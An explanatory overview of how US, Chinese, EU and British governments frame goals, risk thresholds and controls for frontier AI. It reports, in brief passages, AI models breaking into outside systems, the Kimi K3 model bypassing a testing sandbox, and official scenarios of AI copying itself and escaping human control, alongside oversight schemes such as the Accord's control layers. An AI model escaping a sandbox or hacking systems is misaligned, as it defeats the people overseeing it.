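# How governments set goals for transformative AI under catastrophic risk and political pressure

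## What setting a goal for AI involves

Setting a goal for artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding what a country wants from the technology and how much danger it will accept to get it. Governments set these goals in laws, national strategies, executive orders and joint declarations. They hope for faster growth, better medicine and science, and industrial or military strength. Many also acknowledge that the most advanced systems could cause death or damage on a very large scale.

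### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky gave the term this definition, now the usual one, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), when he was choosing priorities for a philanthropic foundation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the change happens over a much shorter time than industrialisation took. The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, partly because it is unclear what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

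Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The level of capability this implies rises every few months, but a law needs a stable definition. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on frontier AI, therefore defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold misses. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review the definition every year.

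Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. (Since September 2026, the US administration has used the capitalised "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.) In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns on the danger, says it expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this framing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than with a separate species. A government can therefore plan for transformative AI without taking a view on superintelligence, though its estimate of the danger will depend heavily on which view it accepts.

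Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills many people or does damage on a national or global scale. SB 53 puts numbers on it. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

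- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

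Lawmakers could have chosen a figure other than 50. A California Assembly analysis from the summer of 2025 describes a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, and the Assembly's analysis from that September has 50. New York's RAISE Act shares the final thresholds, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Companies can set much higher thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The crash of one full airliner would pass California's threshold but fall far short of the company's.

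SB 53 specifies how severe an event must be but gives no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Large developers write and publish their own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk.

Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security, defines it more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It separately defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress enacted both definitions in December 2022 without a numerical threshold for either. An incident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California's law but would fall far short of the federal definition of global catastrophic risk.

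### Goals, constraints, targets and instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen wrote in 1959 that the best way to describe an economic policy is by its aims and its means. The aims are given, and the problem is to find the means. He added that the aims may contradict each other, as they usually do with AI.

For a dangerous technology, it helps to distinguish goals, constraints, targets and instruments. A goal is an end that a government says it pursues, such as growth or public safety. A constraint is a limit that the government must respect, whatever it could gain by breaking it. A target is a measurable value, usually with a date, that officials use to judge progress, such as output growing by 4% a year by 2030 or outside testers examining every frontier model before release. An instrument is something the government can do, such as subsidising research, licensing large training runs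 or making developers liable for harm.

Take an invented country whose officials must choose between three AI policies, and suppose, unrealistically, that they know what each would bring.

| Policy | Growth per year | Catastrophic risk per year | Output after 20 years if all goes well (today = 1) | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 6% | 1% | 3.2 | 18% |
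| Staged | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.4 | 2% |
| Restricted | 2.5% | 0.01% | 1.6 | 0.2% |

The yearly risk is a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster in a given year if one has not happened yet. For a hazard rate *h*, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^20, so a risk of 1% a year gives an 18% chance over 20 years.

If the government tells officials to "maximise growth", they choose the fast policy. This goal gives them only a weak reason to avoid a catastrophe, because it counts the damage, including deaths, only as lost output. Even if a catastrophe would destroy half of the country's output, expected output after 20 years is about 2.9 under the fast policy and 2.4 under the staged one.

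Now change the instruction to "maximise growth while annual catastrophic risk stays below 0.2%". The fast policy is out, and the officials choose the staged one. If the fast policy promised growth of 10% instead of 6%, they would still choose the staged one, because no amount of growth buys an exemption from a constraint. (Economists also model an intermediate form, in which risk has a price and enough growth can pay it.)

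With a limit of 0.05%, the same goal selects the restricted policy, and with a limit of 2% it selects the fast one, so a government that announces a limit without a figure has not yet decided much. The goal also ignores differences in risk below the limit. If officials were offered a fourth policy with growth of 4.6% and a risk of 0.19%, they would have to take it, nearly doubling the risk for an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth. British nuclear regulation avoids this by using two numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable there and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

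AI policy has very few numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. These show that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that risk may be intolerable where "catastrophic risks are present", in a passage quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). This resembles a constraint, but it does not specify how small a chance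 counts as present.

Policy texts also blur the categories. SB 53's opening findings call for rules that "balance" the benefits of AI against potential material risks. Balancing could mean trading risk off against benefits or capping it, and only the first would allow more risk as the benefits grow. The findings then state that the legislature intends to create more transparency. Transparency is an instrument, presumably for public safety, which the same sentence describes as depending partly on the care developers take.

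Confusing the categories causes practical problems. A government generally needs at least as many instruments as it has independent targets. For example, no size of subsidy for data centres will deliver both a chosen rate of growth and a chosen level of safety.

### Why the choice is hard

The gains from AI are close and easy to see. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. The evidence of harm is now solid for some kinds, such as cyberattacks, but for risks from more capable future systems it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave a society exposed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer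 Anthropic and has a stake in the rules, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app. He concedes that good policies were hard to design, even for those who wanted them, while the radical effects were still absent.

Governments also cannot correct some mistakes. A government that restricts AI too tightly can loosen the rules later, but it cannot undo an extinction. On a smaller scale, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. This asymmetry is the main argument for precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proved harm because the possible harm is grave or irreversible. I don't think the argument is decisive on its own, because restrictions can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient waiting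 for a drug that AI would have found.

The risk a country faces also depends on its rivals, which the table does not include. If a rival state's AI programme adds another 0.5% a year, no row meets the 0.2% limit, and neither would closing the domestic programme. The country could then meet the limit only through measures that affect the rival, such as a treaty, export controls or an agreement on pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging development without stopping it. A country that slows down alone gives up its own gains for certain. The American version of this problem is the title of a September 2026 Brookings discussion, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

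Finally, governments have no past frequency from which to estimate the risk. Aircraft engineers have failure rates for parts and records of many millions of flights. With AI, even ten years without a catastrophe would reveal almost nothing, because that would happen 90% of the time if the true risk were 1% a year and 99% of the time if it were 0.1%. Governments could therefore barely distinguish the fast policy from the staged one by experience until it was too late to matter.

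Analysts have tried to solve this problem by estimating the parts of each risk separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks each danger into scenarios, separates the harm that AI would add from the harm that would happen anyway, and uses indicators such as test scores to estimate a model's abilities. The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical limit. Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, is more hopeful. He points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. That would probably improve estimates of what a given disaster would cost. It would do less to improve estimates of the yearly probability, which a constraint like the invented country's is based on.

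### Where political pressure comes from

Public opinion affects what politicians think they can safely propose, although an issue can poll well and still have low salience, meaning it has little effect on how people vote or act. Politicians face direct electoral pressure when candidates win or lose seats over AI, or fear losing them. Money influences policy through lobbying and donations and, in the United States, through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Experts and AI company employees also lobby, through testimony, open letters and public warnings about extinction. Foreign rivalry makes any delay look like it would help a competitor. Accidents and misuse that reach the news can make a hypothetical harm visible within days.

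### What the evidence can answer

Policy documents show what a government says it wants, which may differ from what its officials do. Economic models estimate how much risk would be worth accepting under stated assumptions about how people value income and survival. Official appraisal methods, the rules civil servants use to compare costs and benefits, show how a state already puts a monetary value on deaths and disasters in other fields.

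On the political side, surveys record people's stated views, and experiments can show what changes their answers. In a conjoint experiment, for example, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of each feature. Spending and election records show who paid and who won, but seldom why. To learn why, researchers use case histories of single decisions, which can trace how a particular pressure reached the people in charge but cover only one case each. The history of technologies such as nuclear power shows what governments chose when they faced large gains and grave dangers before, and how those choices held up over decades.

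## What United States policy documents say the goals are

Between October 2023 and September 2026, two presidents issued documents about what the federal government wants from AI. The documents differ in legal force. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a law already gives the president power over them. A plan contains recommendations, and a voluntary accord relies on the companies to keep their word.

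### From "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to "dominance"

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its title, listed in AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, states its main goal. Biden set out eight principles and put safety and security first. The others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Apart from the order of the principles, the list includes no rule for which should give way when two conflict.

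Biden's executive order addressed catastrophic harm through its definition of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. This requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later used in SB 53. The order let officials demand information but did not let them stop a model's release.

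Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The stated policy does not mention workers, catastrophic harm or control of AI systems. The order does set one condition for AI systems, that they must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*.

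Trump's order required agencies to look for measures they had taken under Biden's order and undo those that conflicted with the new policy. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving that policy (Federal Register, 2025).

The emphasis did change, but Biden had also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. The full title of his 2024 national security memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership" and lists safety last.

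### The AI Action Plan

The advisers' plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. In a foreword, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The body of the plan, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by stating that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and must lead in applying them. It gives the government the job of creating the conditions for private companies to achieve both goals.

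The plan is much broader than the January order. It describes a "worker-first AI agenda" and predicts that AI will change how people work in every industry. The Labor Department would pay for rapid retraining and run a research hub to track AI's effect on jobs and plan for different levels of impact. These measures would help workers adjust when their jobs change or disappear, but would not slow the change.

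The plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a defence research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Control is therefore a means to wider military use here, although the same research would help anyone worried about losing control of AI altogether.

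The plan also says that the most powerful models may create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that federal experts test for these risks, and that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The plan lists all of this under "Recommended Policy Actions". Its firmer proposals use federal money. Agencies would limit AI funding to states whose rules might make that funding less effective, and they would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan proposes no similar penalty for developers whose models are dangerous.

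### The order of June 2026

Trump addressed frontier models again on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), commits the government to promoting "AI innovation and security" together. It aims to do this through better-defended computer systems, protection of American intellectual property from theft, and the development of advanced AI capabilities.

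The order gave officials 60 days to design a review of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations and set a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building exceeds the threshold, and the NSA's director decides. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

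Each step needs the developer's consent. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or clearance for new models. If the NSA found a model alarming, its director could warn the developer but could not use the order to delay the release.

The firm requirements again apply to agencies. For example, they had 30 days to issue binding instructions on defending civilian government networks and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Companies can join the clearinghouse voluntarily. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

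Cyberattack is the only grave danger that the order addresses; it does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains that models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. The order gives the federal government a formal interest in models before their release again, but Biden's reporting duties were compulsory and covered more kinds of danger. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is therefore only half right to call the order "a full circle".

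A national security memorandum from the same month treats control differently, as something exercised through the chain of command. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, military and intelligence systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable", and commanders remain accountable for their use. Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or alter a system that the armed forces rely on, so the controls are partly meant to guard against suppliers. The memorandum replaced Biden's and aims for "technological overmatch against every adversary".

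### The Accord and the new name

On September 29, 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

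- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports.

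The Accord covers more dangers than the June order and aims to prevent misbehaviour by models themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements and mentions later laws only as a possibility. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

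On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The stated reason is that the name should reflect the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for Americans (quoted in Kitson 2026, *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), points out that the legal definition has not changed. It still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, so the new term applies even to an email spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

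The new name makes later documents easy to misread. The government states on its site SI.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. Under the order, this may mean only that the country wants to lead in AI, not that it wants to build superintelligence in the older sense. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not all agencies have adopted the term. On December 4, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

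### What changed and what stayed the same

The table compares the main texts. The renaming order has no row because it changes vocabulary more than policy.

| Text | Dominance over rivals | Prosperity | National security | Worker protection | Control of AI systems | Legal duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Leadership, as the last of eight principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with evasion of human control as a danger | Agencies; developers must report |
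| Order 14179 (January 2025) | Yes, as the central policy | Yes, as competitiveness | Yes | No | No | Agencies |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly retraining | As a research aim | None |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Yes | Indirectly, through innovation | Yes, mostly cyber defence | No | No | Agencies |
| Accord (September 2026) | Not among the commitments | Not among the commitments | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not among the commitments | Yes | None |

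The largest change came in January 2025, when dominance replaced safety as the first goal listed and developers no longer had to report. Catastrophic dangers then returned to policy in stages, first in recommendations for research and testing, then in a voluntary cyber review, and finally in promises by the companies, but mandatory reporting did not return. Worker protection appears inconsistently and is missing from both of Trump's orders in the table.

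National security appears throughout these documents, but none of them sets a numerical limit on risk. Biden's 10^26 threshold determined who had to report, and the NSA's cyber threshold determines which models qualify for a voluntary review. Neither caps the chance of a catastrophe. Both presidents named goals and instruments, but in these texts neither set a constraint or gave officials the power to block a dangerous model.

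### Reading intentions from official texts

Official documents record how a government justifies a decision, which may differ from its actual reasons. Trump opens the June order by praising his own removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. That opening would suit an order with no testing, and it does little to explain why he had now decided to invite the NSA to examine models before release.

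"Dominance" is especially hard to interpret because the documents don't settle whether it is a means or an end. In Order 14179 it is a means to flourishing, competitiveness and security. Trump's December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which is mainly about state AI laws, makes it one of the ends by saying that AI leadership will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The order that began the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, describes a "race for global technology dominance", according to the copy in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The difference would matter if a slower and safer path offered Americans more prosperity but a smaller lead over China, because only a government that wanted dominance as a means to other goals should take that path.

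Omissions are weak evidence too. The June order leaves out biological weapons, but this doesn't show that the administration was indifferent to them. The order had a narrower subject, and the Action Plan had covered them a year earlier, as the Accord did three months later. Repeated omissions are more informative. In March 2026 Trump proposed a framework for national AI legislation, which the White House describes as covering the "most pressing policy topics". Its summary lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

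A policy document can also name a risk without providing the means to manage it. The Action Plan warns that frontier models are hard to predict, and proposes a research programme and a hackathon in response. Both may be useful, but neither would let an official act if a model began to behave dangerously.

### The case for light rules

The administration mainly argues that heavy regulation would make the country lose its lead. In the June order, Trump attributes that lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Action Plan says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also says the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large organisations, including those in healthcare, and attributes this partly to complex regulation.

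Another argument for speed is security. The June order calls for rapid deployment of "the best and most secure technology" against threats and seeks to get AI tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Delay could leave these organisations exposed to attackers who already have capable models. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

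The security argument is persuasive for defensive tools but much weaker as a general case for light rules, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. That is why the same order provides for a review before release. The claim about the American lead is also hard to assess, since the texts do not estimate how much any particular rule would slow the industry or how much harm it would prevent. The Action Plan partly weakens its own complaint about red tape by listing distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes of slow adoption, which suggests that some rules would speed adoption up. It says states may pass "prudent laws" that are not too restrictive, but does not explain how to recognise one.

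### RAND's criticism

Two publications from RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute, argue that the government has not thought broadly enough about its goals. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe the Action Plan as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. They think a plan for the technology is necessary but is not a sufficient strategy for a country that AI may transform. They compare six archetypal strategies and recommend starting with "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking under any of them. The 2026 texts came after this criticism, but they mostly add further steps and still don't specify how much of one goal the government would give up for another.

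Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, questions the idea of a single AI race. Drawing on earlier work, he distinguishes five contests: developing artificial general intelligence, adopting AI across the economy, leading the global AI market, using AI for military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Federal documents focus mostly on the first four. Jackson argues that a country should maximise its net benefit from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects damaging incidents to become routine because companies are putting unpredictable systems into networks that are already complex and tightly connected.

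An example with invented numbers shows how this could change which country wins. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 a year from it, but loses 60 a year to incidents. A second country starts three years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20 because it is better prepared. The first country nets 40 a year and the second nets 80. Six years after the first country started, each has a total of 240, and the second country leads from then on.

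The example assumes that the late starter can still collect the full gains. The administration's case assumes the opposite. According to SI.gov, whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". Speed is worth considerable damage if an early lead becomes permanent, but if rivals can catch up, Jackson's advice is better even for a government that cares only about winning. His argument does not cover extreme cases, because a country can average its losses over many years only if it survives them. The incidents he has in mind can cost billions of dollars but remain well below a national catastrophe.

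## What China, Europe, Britain and joint declarations say the goals are

The Chinese government also wants to lead in AI, but in its main plan it measures success by how widely the technology spreads. The European Union (EU) has written its aims into a law, and Britain's fullest statement of its aims is a plan for growth.

### China: wide use under human control

The text with the most weight inside the Chinese state is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Officials call it "AI Plus". The State Council wants AI used throughout science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not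 define this rate, so officials could count people, firms or devices.

The State Council addressed the plan to ministries and provincial governments, which must carry it out. The plan puts no direct duties on companies. Safety does not get its own item until number 14, after items on models, data, computing power, open-source software and talent. The Chinese word used there, *anquan*, covers protection from both accidents and attacks, so an English translation can make the concern look narrower than it is.

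A month earlier, the World AI Conference in Shanghai had published a text for other countries, which appears on a government site as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It appeals to "all parties" but does not bind any of them, including China. The first of its 13 points is about seizing the opportunities of AI, and the tenth is about safety. Under that point, the plan calls for risk assessments, a testing system and shared emergency responses, but it does not mention mass death or loss of control. It gives much more space to helping poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills. This goal has no real equivalent in the American texts, which treat poorer countries mostly as partners and customers.

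China's regulators have written about loss of control more directly. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that in a September 2024 safety framework, drafters working under the country's internet regulator wrote that they could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

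President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". That makes control a goal at the highest political level, but the word is ambiguous. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can mean political control or cybersecurity. A model that refuses to criticise the Communist Party might be controllable in the political sense and still be able to escape from a test environment.

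On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Phoenix's article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), which strongly favours the government, adds that developers would have to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (trial zones with looser rules), and the state would monitor AI's effect on jobs.

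Wang's statement carries only the authority of a press conference, and China still has no national AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes. Officials had made similar promises several times that year. The justice minister did so in March, and in May the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its yearly agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An NDRC spokesman repeated the promise in July, saying that AI should develop both fast and steadily. The "life cycle" phrase has a stronger basis, because the five-year plan presented in March also calls for life-cycle risk management alongside faster breakthroughs in chips and models, as The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports.

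The plainest Chinese statement about extinction came two weeks after Wang's, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Officials can learn from *Qiushi* which ideas the Party finds acceptable, but its essays are neither laws nor instructions. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports this judgement but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does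 not call for slowing down.

The warning takes up one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then asks for safety "red lines", without saying where they lie, and also wants room for industry to experiment. Much of the essay is about diplomacy. Qing Yuan attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026. A government that wants access to foreign chips and a larger role in writing global rules has reason to describe the danger as shared. The essay is therefore poor evidence of how much growth Beijing would give up for safety, though the concern may still be sincere, since the regulators' scenario dates from 2024.

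### The European Union: rights, the market and a delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law in all member states. Its purposes under Article 1 are to improve the functioning of the EU's single market, promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights here include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The word "ensuring" suggests that protection is a constraint, but the article does not specify how high the level must be.

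The Act covers severe dangers under the category of systemic risk, which applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk is one that can spread at scale and could either significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach or foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The introductory recitals give examples, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and models that copy themselves. The law presumes that a model is in this most capable group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Californian threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk is wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number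 of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it includes harm to rights.

The similarly named "high-risk" category covers uses of AI in settings such as hiring, schools, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, so it can include a simple program that ranks job applicants. A frontier model can pose systemic risk before anyone puts it to a particular use.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Developers of AI built into products such as medical devices have until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus gave companies more time to meet rules on discrimination and product safety but left in place the main duties for systemic risk, which address catastrophic danger.

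| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Heads of more than 40 European companies ask for a two-year pause; the Commission refuses |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| April 29, 2026 | Talks between the EU's lawmaking bodies fail |
| May 7, 2026 | They reach a deal after nine hours |
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, six days before the old deadline |

The official aims were to simplify the rules, reduce the burden on companies and deal with "acknowledged implementation challenges", in the words of Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, justified the changes by pointing out that technical standards on how to comply were late and that several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

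The companies that asked for the pause included Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, urged the Commission to pause the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions protested that the Commission was dismantling protections in the name of simplification. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the May deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation.

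The late standards are a good reason for some delay, since a company cannot easily show that it meets standards that are unfinished, but competitiveness may also have played a part. The Commission told reporters in July 2025 that there would be no pause, then proposed one four months later. The law that postponed protection for job applicants and borrowers also tightened the Act in one place, by banning a visible harm with identifiable victims. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban applies from December 2, 2026, to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

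### Britain: growth first, with security beside it

Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and in January 2025 it agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker" as well as a user of other countries' systems. He proposed expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030, and creating zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster. Regulators would have to report each year on how they had enabled growth through AI. Clifford also wanted the government to keep funding its AI Safety Institute, partly because people would be more likely to adopt the technology if they trusted it.

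The following month Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed that body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on freedom of speech. This narrowed the official goal, but the institute still worked on loss of control. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox the institute was using to test it.

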